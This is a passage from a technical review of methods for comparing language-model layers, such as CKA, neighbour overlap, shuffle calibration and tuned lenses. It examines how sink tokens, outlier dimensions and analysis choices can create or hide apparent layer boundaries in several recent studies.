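Shi and colleagues also found that neighbour overlap can depend heavily on preprocessing. They asked whether larger BLOOMZ language models resemble vision models more closely at middle depth. When they clipped extreme values and scaled each state to unit length, neighbour overlap rose with model size (a rank correlation of 0.84). When they only scaled the states, it fell (−0.92). The correlation for CKA also reversed, from 0.70 with clipping to −1.00 without it. Because the two measures agreed with each other under both procedures, their agreement could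 not show which trend was right.

### How gradual change can look like a boundary

A neighbour list fully counts tokens just inside its cutoff and ignores those just outside. Shi and colleagues prove that the expected number of neighbours replaced between two sets of states is close to the expected number of points that cross this cutoff. A tiny change in distance can move many points across it at once.

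Suppose 40 tokens form four groups of ten, which combine two topics with two languages. One coordinate separates the topics, another separates the languages, and tokens within a group are almost identical. At each layer, the topic coordinate shrinks by 0.02 and the language coordinate grows by 0.02:

| Layer | Topic coordinate | Language coordinate | CKA with previous layer | Overlap of 19 neighbours with previous layer |
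|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.05 | ±0.95 | – | – |
| 2 | ±1.03 | ±0.97 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 3 | ±1.01 | ±0.99 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 4 | ±0.99 | ±1.01 | 0.999 | 0.47 |
| 5 | ±0.97 | ±1.03 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

Each token's nine closest neighbours come from its own group. The next ten share its topic up to layer 3 and its language from layer 4. The neighbour overlap therefore drops to 9/19 at layer 4, although the states change by the same small amount at every layer. TSI also drops at layer 4, to 0.87, because it too depends on which distance is larger.

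The drop reflects a real change in which tokens are closest, but it is poor evidence that the model starts a new stage of processing at layer 4. Varying k is a useful check. With 9 or 29 neighbours, the overlap in this example stays at 1 throughout, because the cutoff no longer falls between the two competing groups. If a boundary appears only in a narrow range of k, plotting the distances themselves will show whether they also change abruptly.

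### Whether one measure is best

In the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues found no measure that performed best across all tasks. Averaged over the six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. Neighbour overlap did best in vision. Even for a single language model and dataset, BERT on film reviews, the ranking depended on the test:

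| Test | CKA | RSA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with differences in the models' outputs | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Separating models trained on different shares of random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Separating models that rely on different shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Separating models trained on differently altered data | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Correlation with the distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

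The last test is the most relevant to layer boundaries, and the three measures tie on it. A measure does well on this test if it scores nearby layers as more similar than distant ones. A measure dominated by one coordinate that grows steadily with depth could therefore pass easily, while one that correctly detected a sharp boundary could lose points for scoring the neighbouring layers on either side as dissimilar. The benchmark also doesn't add outliers, so CKA ranking first for language is not evidence that it is robust to massive activations.

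The choice of similarity measure can affect a study's conclusion. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested whether image networks become more alike when trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. On ImageNet1k, results from CKA, Procrustes, neighbour overlap and a topological measure all suggested that they do. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only neighbour overlap correlated significantly with this resistance.

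Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, but this adds evidence only if the measures can give different results. Shi and colleagues examined spanning-tree overlap, which researchers had used as evidence of shared global structure. It compares the shortest networks of links that connect all the points in each set. Such a network always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models. Spanning-tree overlap therefore mostly repeats the overlap of single nearest neighbours. Linear CKA and Euclidean neighbour overlap are a more informative pair, because a single extreme token can dominate CKA but barely affects the neighbours of other tokens.

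## Testing whether a control removed an artifact or created one

A control can create a boundary between layers as well as remove one, for example when a researcher deletes different coordinates from adjacent layers. The control therefore needs its own tests, each of which it could fail.

### Removing something else of the same size

A random-removal baseline tests whether the choice of removed dimensions matters. Suppose CKA drops by 0.40 at layer 5, and deleting five outlier dimensions shrinks the drop to 0.05. The researcher then deletes five random dimensions instead, repeats this 200 times, and records the drop each time. If many of the random deletions shrink the drop as much, the outlier dimensions did not cause it.

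*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) applies the same idea to rows. It estimates how many directions a model's token embeddings vary in locally, before and after removing the shortest 10% of them. For comparison, it repeats the estimate with a random 10% or the longest 10% removed instead. In the seven models where the estimate collapsed, it puts back a random quarter, half and three quarters of the removed rows. Re-insertion would also be useful for layer comparisons, because an effect that depends on one or two rows returns all at once when those rows do, rather than gradually like an effect spread over many rows.

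The baseline has to remove as much variance as the control does, and removing the same number of directions does not ensure this. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a study of how to strip sensitive information from exported states, removed 100 dimensions each with its main method, with principal components and with random directions. But in a layer of width d, k random directions account on average for only k/d of the variance. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned direction accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance across five sets of states, while random directions averaged 0.049% to 0.259%. None of 500 random directions accounted for as much as the learned one. Removing almost any high-variance direction could therefore have a greater effect than removing random ones.

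High-variance directions unrelated to the suspected cause are a harder test than random directions. Punglia and colleagues measured how much of the difference between translations of a problem lies in their language subspace. In Qwen2.5-7B, 100 random directions captured 2.8% of it and a language subspace of the same size captured 74.0%. This gap is not decisive, because 100 of the model's 3,584 dimensions is also 2.8%, so the random directions captured only what their number predicts. Ten high-variance directions found without language labels captured more than the simpler language subspace in two of the four models (26.5% against 24.0% in R1-Distill-7B, and 34.6% against 32.8% in GLM-Z1-9B).

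Sometimes no comparable direction exists, as when one coordinate accounts for 59% of the variance. Instead of deleting that coordinate, the researcher can shuffle its values among the tokens, separately at each layer. This preserves its mean and variance but removes its information about the text and its correlation between layers. If a dip in entropy remains after the shuffle, it probably reflects only the coordinate's size.

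### Planting a known boundary

Another test is to run the whole analysis on data whose boundary the researcher already knows. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) does part of this. It divides three models into phases according to the cosine similarity between layers. In GPT-2, similarity is 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half. With random embeddings, similarity stays above 0.92 at every layer and the phases disappear, so the method does not find phases in all data. However, random embeddings probably lack the extreme coordinates of a trained model, so the test can't rule out that those coordinates produced the phases.

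A stronger test plants the suspected artifact too. Start with random states of width 768 and let each layer change them slightly:

hₗ₊₁ = √0.95 hₗ + √0.05 eₗ

Here eₗ is new random noise, and every coordinate has variance one. With enough tokens, the CKA between neighbouring layers is 0.95 at every depth, so the data contain no boundary. In an abrupt version, layer 16 keeps only 60% of the variance instead of 95%, and CKA drops to 0.60 there. We then add an outlier dimension to both versions by adding +60 or −60, depending on the token, to one coordinate from layer 5 on. The table shows each layer's CKA with the previous layer, calculated from the formulas.

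| Analysis | Layer 5 | Layer 16, smooth version | Layer 16, abrupt version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| No control | 0.01 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Excluding the first token | 0.01 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Clipping at three standard deviations | 0.01 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Standardizing each layer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Deleting the coordinate from every layer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

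Without a control, the analysis shows a false boundary at layer 5 and misses the real one at layer 16. Excluding the first token fails because the outlier affects every token. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* uses clipping, which fails because ±60 is within three standard deviations of the mean.

A control can pass this test and still fail on some models. For example, deleting the highest-variance coordinate separately at each layer would pass, but it fails when two large coordinates swap rank between layers. The planted data should therefore contain whatever extremes the real model has. One way to ensure this is to take the real states at two distant layers, such as 4 and 28, and replace the states between them with weighted averages that move from one to the other in equal steps. These states keep the real tokens, sinks and outliers but change smoothly by construction,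 so a sharp break in the results must come from the control or the measure.

### Estimating the control on separate tokens

Means, covariances and lists of outliers can overfit the texts used to estimate them. To test for this, a researcher can estimate them on one half of the texts, apply them to the other half, and then swap the halves. A boundary that appears only when both steps use the same texts is probably an artifact of estimation.

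A different kind of text makes the test harder. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, Punglia and colleagues' simpler ten-dimensional subspace captured 43.1% of the translation differences in new MATH problems but only 29.7% in MGSM problems. They estimated the subspace for the MGSM test from twice as many problems, which should have helped, so the change of texts is the more likely reason for the drop. A control estimated on encyclopedia articles could likewise remove less of an artifact from dialogue or code than from other articles.

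Splitting the texts in half and comparing the results cannot detect an artifact that every text contains. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, make this point about acoustic measurements of vowels. Two halves of their recordings agreed almost perfectly, with a median reliability of 0.997 across languages, but a consistent error in the measurements would have appeared in both halves. So would the effect of a sink token at the start of every text.

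### The chance value of CKA

Even a sound control can leave a misleading score if the sample is too small. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, by Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, quotes an approximation for the CKA of two unrelated random matrices. If both have n rows and d columns, it reduces to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

For 768 columns and 10,000 rows this gives 0.07, the chance value in the opening table. For 4,096 columns and 1,024 rows it gives 0.80. The chance value for real layers is usually lower because it depends on the participation ratio.

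The bias comes from the diagonal of XXᵀ, the table of dot products between rows. In wide data, each row has a far larger dot product with itself than with any other row. Both layers have such a diagonal, so their tables look alike even if everything else differs. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero. If K and L are the resulting tables for the two layers, it computes

HSIC(K, L) = [tr(KL) + S(K)S(L)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·1ᵀKL1/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

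where S is the sum of all entries and 1 is a column of ones. The last two terms inside the brackets do the centring. The score is then HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L)), which is close to zero for unrelated layers and can be slightly negative. According to Murphy and colleagues, Kornblith and colleagues added this correction in an updated version of their paper.

In 2024, Murphy and colleagues showed the effect of bias in centered kernel alignment (CKA) by comparing two image networks with brain recordings of people viewing the same pictures. They then repeated the comparison with each recording paired with the wrong picture. This shuffling barely changed ordinary CKA for fMRI recordings and did not change it at all for MEG. Debiased CKA fell to zero for the shuffled data, while for the correctly paired data it was slightly positive for fMRI and about zero for MEG. Without the shuffled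 comparison, the high ordinary scores would have looked like evidence that the networks resemble the brain.

### Null calibration step by step

Debiasing works only for measures with a known formula for the bias. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić propose a correction for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score s between layers X and Y on n matched inputs.
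2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input's state in X meets a random input's state in Y, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. They recommend at least 200.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s, and take the value that about 95% of them do not exceed. With K = 200, this critical value τ is the 191st smallest of 201.
4. Rescale the score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

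calibrated score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

With K shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed score s)/(K + 1), so 200 shuffles cannot give a value below 1/201.

An example shows why the rescaling works. Suppose all coordinates have equal variance and the CKA would be c with unlimited data. With n inputs and width d, the expected score is roughly

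s = (c + d/n)/(1 + d/n)

If c is 0.25 and d/n is 4, the raw score is 0.85. Unrelated layers would score 0.80, so the correction recovers c as (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25. The real result is slightly lower because τ lies above the average shuffled score. Gröger and colleagues prove that the raw score approaches 1 as width grows with n fixed, however weak the true similarity. They also found the effect in trained image networks, where the critical value for 1,024 images rose with the combined width of the two networks (correlation 0.88).

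Reporting the best match among many layer pairs inflates scores further, even when each pair is calibrated separately. Comparing every layer of one 12-layer model with every layer of another gives 144 chances for a high score. If each unrelated pair had a 5% chance of exceeding its own critical value and the pairs were independent, at least one would almost certainly do so. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the effective number of chances is smaller, but it still tends to grow with depth.

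The solution is to repeat the search inside every shuffle. Each time, the researcher applies the same shuffle to all layers of one model, computes the scores for all layer pairs, and keeps the highest. The researcher then sets the critical value from these highest scores. Sharing the shuffle across layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so the search has as many effective chances to find a high score in the shuffled data as in the real data.

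### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models trained on different kinds of data become more alike as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language models' capability ranking.

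| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The similarity remained, since all 204 pairs scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. The evidence that global similarity grows with capability became weaker, although a correlation of 0.45 is not obviously zero. Debiasing alone left a correlation of 0.65, perhaps because it corrects each score for width but not for the search over layers. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

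In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues used the same procedure, with one shuffle for all layers and 500 repetitions, but interpreted the results differently. They measured how many links the two models' shortest spanning trees share, which also grew with model size after calibration. They therefore argue that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but not on the distances between them. The scores fell when they gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. Under a moderately strict weighting rule, neighbour overlap kept 5.8% of its original value and spanning-tree overlap kept 5.5%.

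Calibration cannot show that two measures provide separate evidence. A shortest spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so the local and global measures partly count the same links. This could explain some of the 0.968 rank correlation between their calibrated overlaps across the 204 pairs, which You et al. take as a sign that local and global agreement go together.

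Calibration by shuffling is also of limited use for testing a layer boundary. Shuffling tests whether two layers are related at all, and neighbouring layers of one model nearly always are. A claim about a boundary concerns how quickly their similarity changes, so planted data that change smoothly across layers are a better null.

### A shared sink token passes calibration

Suppose two otherwise unrelated layers share a sink token, one of 10,000 tokens, with the value 6,000 in one coordinate in each layer. Their CKA is above 0.99. Shuffling the rows of one layer almost always separates the two sink rows, and CKA falls below 0.001. The critical value is therefore close to zero, and the calibrated score is still above 0.99. Calibration tests whether the match between rows matters, and here it does, but only because of one row. The sink even makes the test easier to pass, since the shuffled scores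 would be about 0.07 without it.

Debiased CKA handles this example better. The largest entry in each table of dot products is the sink's product with itself. Debiasing discards this entry along with the rest of the diagonal, so the score falls to about zero. This no longer works if the sample contains two sinks, for example from two texts, because their product with each other is off the diagonal and debiasing keeps it.

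Gröger and colleagues state that their guarantees require exchangeable inputs, meaning that all pairings are equally likely under the null hypothesis. For grouped data, they recommend shuffles that preserve the groups. With language models, a researcher can cut the texts to equal length and swap whole texts, so that the states of text 12 in one layer are paired, position by position, with those of text 57 in the other. First tokens are still paired with first tokens, so the sinks still match and the shuffled scores stay high. Swapping whole texts also keeps neighbouring tokens together, which matters because they are not independent.

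Full stops occur at different positions, so they need to be grouped by token type. For example, the shuffle would swap the first full stop of one text only with the first full stops of other texts. Very small groups are a problem because a random shuffle leaves an average of one member of each group in place. In groups of two, this means that half the rows keep their original match on average. The choice of groups also changes what the calibrated score measures. If each token can be swapped only with other occurrences of the same word, the score measures similarity beyond word identity.

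Shuffling by position works fully only if the sink is the same in every text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value varies across texts by about 5.5% of its average, and two layers share these variations. With texts of 100 tokens, shuffling lowers the CKA from almost exactly 1 to about 0.994. But the rescaling divides the difference of 0.006 by 1 − 0.994, so the calibrated score is again close to 1, even if the ordinary tokens have nothing in common. Deleting the sinks first and then shuffling the remaining tokens within positions is safer.

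### The choice of inputs

Every similarity score depends on which inputs the researcher compares, and excluding tokens is one way of changing those inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much the choice of inputs matters for vowels, where acoustics provides an outside standard. The resonances of the vocal tract give each vowel a position in a two-dimensional space. The two researchers used RSA to compare the distances between vowels in that space with the distances in 27 sets of model states or sound features, across 15 languages.

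The effect of interest was how much better pre-trained models matched the acoustic distances than simple spectral features did. In English, which has 28 vowel categories in the data, this advantage was 0.0545. To test how it depended on the categories, 500 random subsets were drawn at each of six sizes. The advantages for any two five-vowel subsets differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the 0.0545 advantage. The number of categories had little effect on the average advantage, which changed by only 0.005 between 5 and 28 categories.

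Five categories give only ten pairwise distances, so some instability is unavoidable. When Khaous and Wisniewski allowed only subsets about as spread out as real vowel systems, the variation fell by a fifth, but what remained was still twice as large as the effect. The correlation between model rankings from two random subsets rose from 0.54 with five categories to 0.93 with fourteen. A comparison of layers on thousands of separate tokens should depend less on individual inputs, but a comparison that first averages tokens into a few word classes or languages has the same weakness.

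Excluding short vowel recordings also affected the results. Khaous and Wisniewski varied the minimum length from 0 to 100 milliseconds, and in Polish the lead of spectral features over the pre-trained models shrank from 0.047 to 0.002. The researchers had predicted that the rule would affect results most in languages where it most changed the mix of vowels, but the correlation across languages was only 0.12. Researchers who exclude recordings therefore need to repeat the analysis under several rules, because comparing the kept and discarded recordings doesn't reliably show how much a rule affects the results.

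### The order of the steps

When an analysis combines several controls, their order affects the result. The safest order follows from what each step uses:

1. **Tokens.** Sinks come out first because they distort every later statistic, including the standard deviation. If the researcher looks for outlier dimensions before removing the sinks, the list can include coordinates that are extreme on a single token and ordinary everywhere else.
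2. **Dimensions.** Outlier dimensions have to go before scaling. After standardization every coordinate has variance one, so a search by variance can no longer find them.
3. **Scaling.** The researcher computes means and standard deviations from the remaining rows and columns. Whitening also belongs here, provided that there are far more tokens than dimensions.
4. **Measure.** Similarity and its calibration come last, on states that no later step will change.

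Large coordinates should be deleted before each state is scaled to unit length, because the reverse order can create a difference between tokens. For example, two tokens might each have 767 ordinary coordinates of size 1 and one large coordinate, which is 60 in the first token and 20 in the second. Their lengths are 66.1 and 34.2. If the researcher scales both to length 1 and then deletes the large coordinate, the remaining parts have lengths of 0.42 and 0.81. The second token is now almost twice as long as the first, only because the deleted coordinates differed. Deleting first gives both tokens length 1 after scaling.

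The researcher doesn't need to recompute a layer's overall means or standard deviations after each shuffle, since they don't depend on the order of its rows. But any choice that uses the match between layers has to be repeated for each shuffle. For example, if the researcher tried removing different numbers of coordinates and kept the number that gave the highest CKA, they have to repeat that choice, just as they repeat the search for the best layer.

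### Reporting all reasonable combinations

Even with a fixed order, each step leaves several defensible options. A researcher might consider three sets of tokens (all, all but the first, all but every flagged sink), three sets of dimensions, three kinds of scaling and two measures, which makes 54 combinations. If each had an independent 5% chance of producing a false boundary, at least one would produce it 94% of the time. The combinations overlap, so the true figure is lower, but choosing among them after seeing the results has the same effect as choosing the best of many layers.

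Researchers differ in such choices. Khaous and Wisniewski cite a brain-imaging project in which seventy teams received the same data and the same nine hypotheses, used seventy different workflows, and reported different results. In their own study, 46% of the models' reported advantage came from comparing each model at its best layer with a baseline that has only one layer.

The researcher should therefore list the combinations before looking at the results, leave out those that fail on planted data, and report the rest. For a layer boundary, the report could give the depth and size of the largest change under each combination. A count of successes isn't enough, because some combinations always give the same result. For example, subtracting the mean before linear CKA gives exactly the same result as leaving the data uncentred, so counting both would overstate the agreement.

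Which combinations fail is more informative than how many fail. Suppose the boundary appears in 36 of the 54 combinations and disappears in the 18 that exclude every flagged sink. The boundary then depends on the sinks, even though it appears in two thirds of the combinations.

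## How much agreement about layer boundaries survives the controls

Four recent studies combine several kinds of measurement to divide the layers of language models into stages. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Xu, 2025) merged CKA, probes and attention patterns into one curve. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the entropy valley with attention sinks and with lens and probe results. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) worked mainly from the matrices of tuned lenses. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) used CKA and lens readouts to decide which layers to search for concepts.

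| Study | Models | Tools | Boundaries, as a share of depth | Controls reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | eight Llama and Qwen models, 7B to 70B | CKA, probes, attention patterns | first at 5–41%, second at 23–86% | debiased CKA |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | six models in the main comparison, 410M to 8B | entropy, sink rate, lenses, probes | about 20% and 85% | blocking massive activations inside the model |
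| Lombardo and colleagues | eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, 1B to 32B | tuned-lens matrices, logit lens, effective rank | about 20% and 79% | none of the five |
| Gong and colleagues | five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, 8B to 70B | CKA on lens directions, lens readouts | first at 13–43%, second at 91–94% | centring, shuffled positions |

None of the four studies reports applying all five controls to a lens, a probe and a geometry measure in the same model.

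### Three signals that peak at different depths

Zhang and colleagues ran each model on 3,631 Wikipedia paragraphs and averaged each paragraph's states at every layer. They compared each layer with the next by measuring the drop in CKA, the relative change in the accuracy of seven linguistic probes, and the divergence between the two layers' attention patterns. They added the three resulting curves with weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, looked for prominent peaks at least three layers apart, and found exactly two in every model.

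The authors emphasise that the first boundary falls at 31% to 41% of depth in all four Llama models, whatever their size. The peaks of the separate signals are not this consistent. The numbers below are the layers of the first boundary according to each signal.

| Model | Layers in model | CKA | Probes | Attention | Combined curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 3 | 15 | 4 | 15 |
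| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 28 |

The combined boundary matches the attention peak in Llama-2-7B and the probe peak in Llama-2-13B. In Llama-3-70B, the first boundary is at layer 3 or 4 in all three signals but at layer 28 in the combined curve, where the attention signal has its second peak. The cluster at 31–41% therefore comes from different signals in different models. Zhang and colleagues state that CKA agrees with the combined first boundary in six of the eight models, but their tables show an exact match in only three.

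The gap between the earliest and latest of the three signals averages 6 layers (18% of the model's depth) for the first boundary and 16 layers (38%) for the second. If each tool had placed two peaks at random depths, the expected gap would be about 40% for either boundary, or slightly less given the three-layer minimum distance. The tools agree better than chance on the first boundary but hardly at all on the second.

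Resampling the data gives similar results. In seven of the eight models, the 95% intervals for the boundaries are 17 to 60 layers wide, and in Llama-3-70B they cover about three quarters of the network. Zhang and colleagues attribute this width to gradual transitions, which is possible, but gradual transitions are also weak evidence for discrete stages. In Qwen1.5-14B, the intervals are at most two layers wide, but the second boundary, at layer 9, falls outside its own interval of layers 6 to 8.

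A further test added noise to the detected segments and to segments with random boundaries. It gave a p-value of 1.00 in all eight models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the small number of random trials, 20 per model, and say they have not confirmed that their boundaries are causally important.

### Whether different statistics give independent evidence

Zhang and colleagues argue that the three signals "share no data-level statistics", since one uses distances, another classification accuracy and the third attention weights. But all three depend on the same states. The attention that token t pays to token k in one head is proportional to

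exp((W_Q h̃ₜ)·(W_K h̃ₖ)/√m)

where h̃ is the normalised state, m is the width of the head, and W_Q and W_K are fixed matrices. Once the model is trained, a change in the states can therefore alter the attention pattern, the CKA score and the probe's input together.

Tools that use different formulas make independent errors only if the causes of those errors differ. Suppose each of three tools has a 10% chance of showing a false jump at some layer. If the errors are independent, all three show a false jump together 0.1% of the time. If instead a shared cause produces a false jump in all three 5% of the time, and the rest of each tool's 10% error rate is independent, joint false jumps are about 50 times as common.

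A sink token could plausibly explain both the CKA and the probe results. The paragraphs differ in length, and a sink token's large activation adds less to the average of a longer paragraph. Paragraph length could therefore determine much of the CKA score wherever that activation is present, and CKA would drop where the activation appears and where it disappears. The activation could also affect the probes, because they are small two-layer networks with weight decay and early stopping, which makes their training sensitive to scale.

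But the measured boundaries don't fit this explanation well. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that the massive activations of Llama 2 7B begin at layer 2 and end at layer 31, while the CKA signal peaks at layers 6 and 19. A single dominant cause would also have made the three signals peak together, which they rarely do. This disagreement is evidence against a common-cause artifact, but equally against the claim that all three tools detect the same boundary.

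### Three phases in the matrices of tuned lenses

Lombardo and colleagues write the tuned lens's map as (I + A)h + b and take the leading right singular vectors of A, which are the input directions that the lens corrects most. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they measure how closely the two sets of directions align by taking the mean cosine of the angles between the subspaces. This similarity rises in the early layers, stays nearly flat through the middle and falls near the end. On average, the three phases take up 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the depth.

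The method of finding the boundaries guarantees three phases. It splits the curve at the middle layer, draws a straight line between the ends of each half, and places a boundary at the layer farthest from each line. There is always one boundary in each half, even if nothing changes abruptly. For example, take the smooth curve

s(x) = 1 − |2x − 1|³

where x runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. In the first half, the point farthest from the line is at x = (1 − 1/√3)/2, or 0.21. By symmetry, the other boundary is at 0.79. The detector would report phases of 21%, 58% and 21%, almost exactly the published averages, on a curve without any sharp transition.

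Lombardo and colleagues test the shape of their curves and find that smooth single-peaked functions fit well, with R² above 0.9 for most models. This supports the description of a rise, a plateau and a descent, but not the existence of sharp borders. The boundary positions also change little as the share of directions kept varies from 1% to 50%. This shows the procedure is stable, but it would also be stable on the smooth curve above.

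Comparing models of different depths gives better evidence. If the curve stretched in proportion to depth, each additional layer would lengthen the three phases by 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21 layers respectively.

| Extra layers per additional layer of depth | Early phase | Middle phase | Late phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve that stretches | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| OLMo2 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

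The OLMo2 models are close to the stretching curve, but in Qwen2.5 almost all the extra layers in deeper models go to the middle phase, which the detector alone would not produce. The claim that the first and last phases need a nearly fixed number of layers therefore has good support in Qwen2.5 but little in OLMo2.

Massive activations on the first token probably don't explain the overall shape. Gahtan and colleagues found that the first token's activation vector in OLMo-2-7B is never more than about 1.5 times as long as the others, yet the OLMo2 models have the same rise, plateau and descent as Qwen2.5. This comparison is evidence that the pattern can occur without a massive first-token activation, but it doesn't replace a test that deletes sink tokens.

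Outlier dimensions are harder to rule out. A tuned lens refitted after standardization makes the same predictions if it reaches the optimum, but its matrix changes. Suppose A is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5, so its leading direction is the first coordinate. The map I + A then has entries 2 and 1.5. If a researcher divides the second coordinate by 10, the map needs entries 2 and 15 to produce the same output. The new A has entries 1 and 14, and its leading direction is the second coordinate. The phases could therefore depend on the units of the residual stream. Training lenses on standardized states would test this.

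### Similar boundaries with opposite geometry

Queipo-de-Llano et al. and Lombardo et al. both place a long middle phase between about 20% and 80–85% of depth. This is not a replication, because the geometry they report is nearly opposite. In the entropy valley described by Queipo-de-Llano et al., the states collapse onto very few directions. In the tuned-lens study by Lombardo et al., the effective rank of the states rises during the first phase and then stays roughly stable, with only a modest dip in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

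The difference may come from the formula. Lombardo and colleagues don't define effective rank, but a common version takes the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, without squaring them. If one singular value is 100 and another 1,000 values are 1, this version gives an effective rank of about 720. Squaring the values first, as matrix-based entropy does, gives about 2.5. The same layer can look rich or collapsed depending on the formula. The two studies also used different models and grouped tokens differently, so their agreement on depth does not mean they agree about what happens there.

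### How far lenses agree with each other

The three-phase study also shows that the choice of lens affects where a transition appears. At layer 1, the tuned lens ranks the model's final prediction first for between a fifth and a third of tokens, and its accuracy rises steadily from there. The logit lens does so for about 1% of tokens in the first phase, 3–10% in the second and 30–50% in the last. The tuned lens results suggest that much of this late jump occurs because the states become readable by the output matrix. A researcher with only the logit lens could instead conclude that the model forms most predictions near the end. The tuned lens's early accuracy doesn't prove that the model has settled on a prediction at layer 1, since a trained map can also learn which tokens usually follow others.

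Even two lenses of the same type can disagree in the early layers. On GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues compared a full tuned lens with one restricted to rank 64. The two chose the same top token 88.8% of the time at the final layer but only 56.7% at layer 0, and 70.3% on average. The restriction explains only part of the gap, since a low-rank lens with as many parameters as the full one still matched it only 79.3% of the time on average. Pettyjohn and colleagues report that low-rank lenses also preserve prediction quality in models with 8 billion parameters, but similar overall quality does not imply that two lenses would place an early boundary at the same layer.

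Gong and colleagues use a third type, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which estimates how a small change in a state affects the model's final states on average. If J is this average derivative at a layer, the direction that favours a vocabulary token w is

d(w) = JᵀΓu_w

where u_w is the token's row in the output matrix and Γ contains the learned factors of the final normalisation. At each layer they collect the directions for the whole vocabulary and compare layers with linear CKA. They combine this with four other measurements: next-token accuracy, how concentrated the lens's scores are, how long its top prediction persists compared with shuffled positions, and the number of effective dimensions.

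From these they select a "workspace band" of middle layers:

| Model | Layers in model | Band | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4–29 | 13–91% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 6–44 | 13–92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 6–37 | 15–93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 8–59 | 13–92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 34–75 | 43–94% |

The rows in this CKA are vocabulary tokens rather than tokens in a text, so a sink token cannot appear as an extreme row. But the geometry and all four readouts use the same lens, so any error in J can affect all of them, and every layer's directions share the same output matrix. Gong and colleagues note that high concentration in the early layers can reflect anisotropy in the output matrix and in the lens, so they treat concentration only as supporting evidence. They did not recompute concentration after removing dominant directions.

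They fixed the bands before testing their concept-reading method, so they could not choose the layers that gave the best results. But they weighed the diagnostics by judgement, so another researcher might draw the bands differently. The bands also do not support the stable Llama boundary in the 2025 study. Their lower limit is at 13% of depth in the 8B Llama model and 43% in the 70B one, whereas Zhang and colleagues placed their first boundary at 41% and 35% in earlier models of the same sizes.

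### Lens and probe profiles inside the entropy valley

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that layer-to-layer changes in the first token's norm correlate strongly with changes in entropy, averaging −0.9 over six models, and less strongly with changes in the sink rate (0.58). Their theorem predicts the close link with entropy, so the comparison with tasks that measure what the states are useful for is more interesting.

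They compared embedding tasks, which use a layer's states as a summary of the text, with generation tasks, which depend on predicting the next token. Performance on embedding tasks is best somewhere in the middle phase, while performance on generation tasks improves mostly in the second half of that phase. If the phase runs from 20% to 85% of depth, its second half starts at about 52%, so the rise in generation performance begins about 30 percentage points after the entropy drop, or about ten layers later in a 32-layer model.

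These results overlap with the valley but don't mark the same boundary. A randomly placed peak in embedding performance has a 65% chance of falling inside a phase that covers 65% of the depth, and six independent models would all have their peaks there 7.5% of the time. The generation results are further from the onset of the valley and closer to its middle. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward parts need several layers of processing before predictions improve. If so, the entropy drop may be a precondition for the later change rather than another measurement of it.

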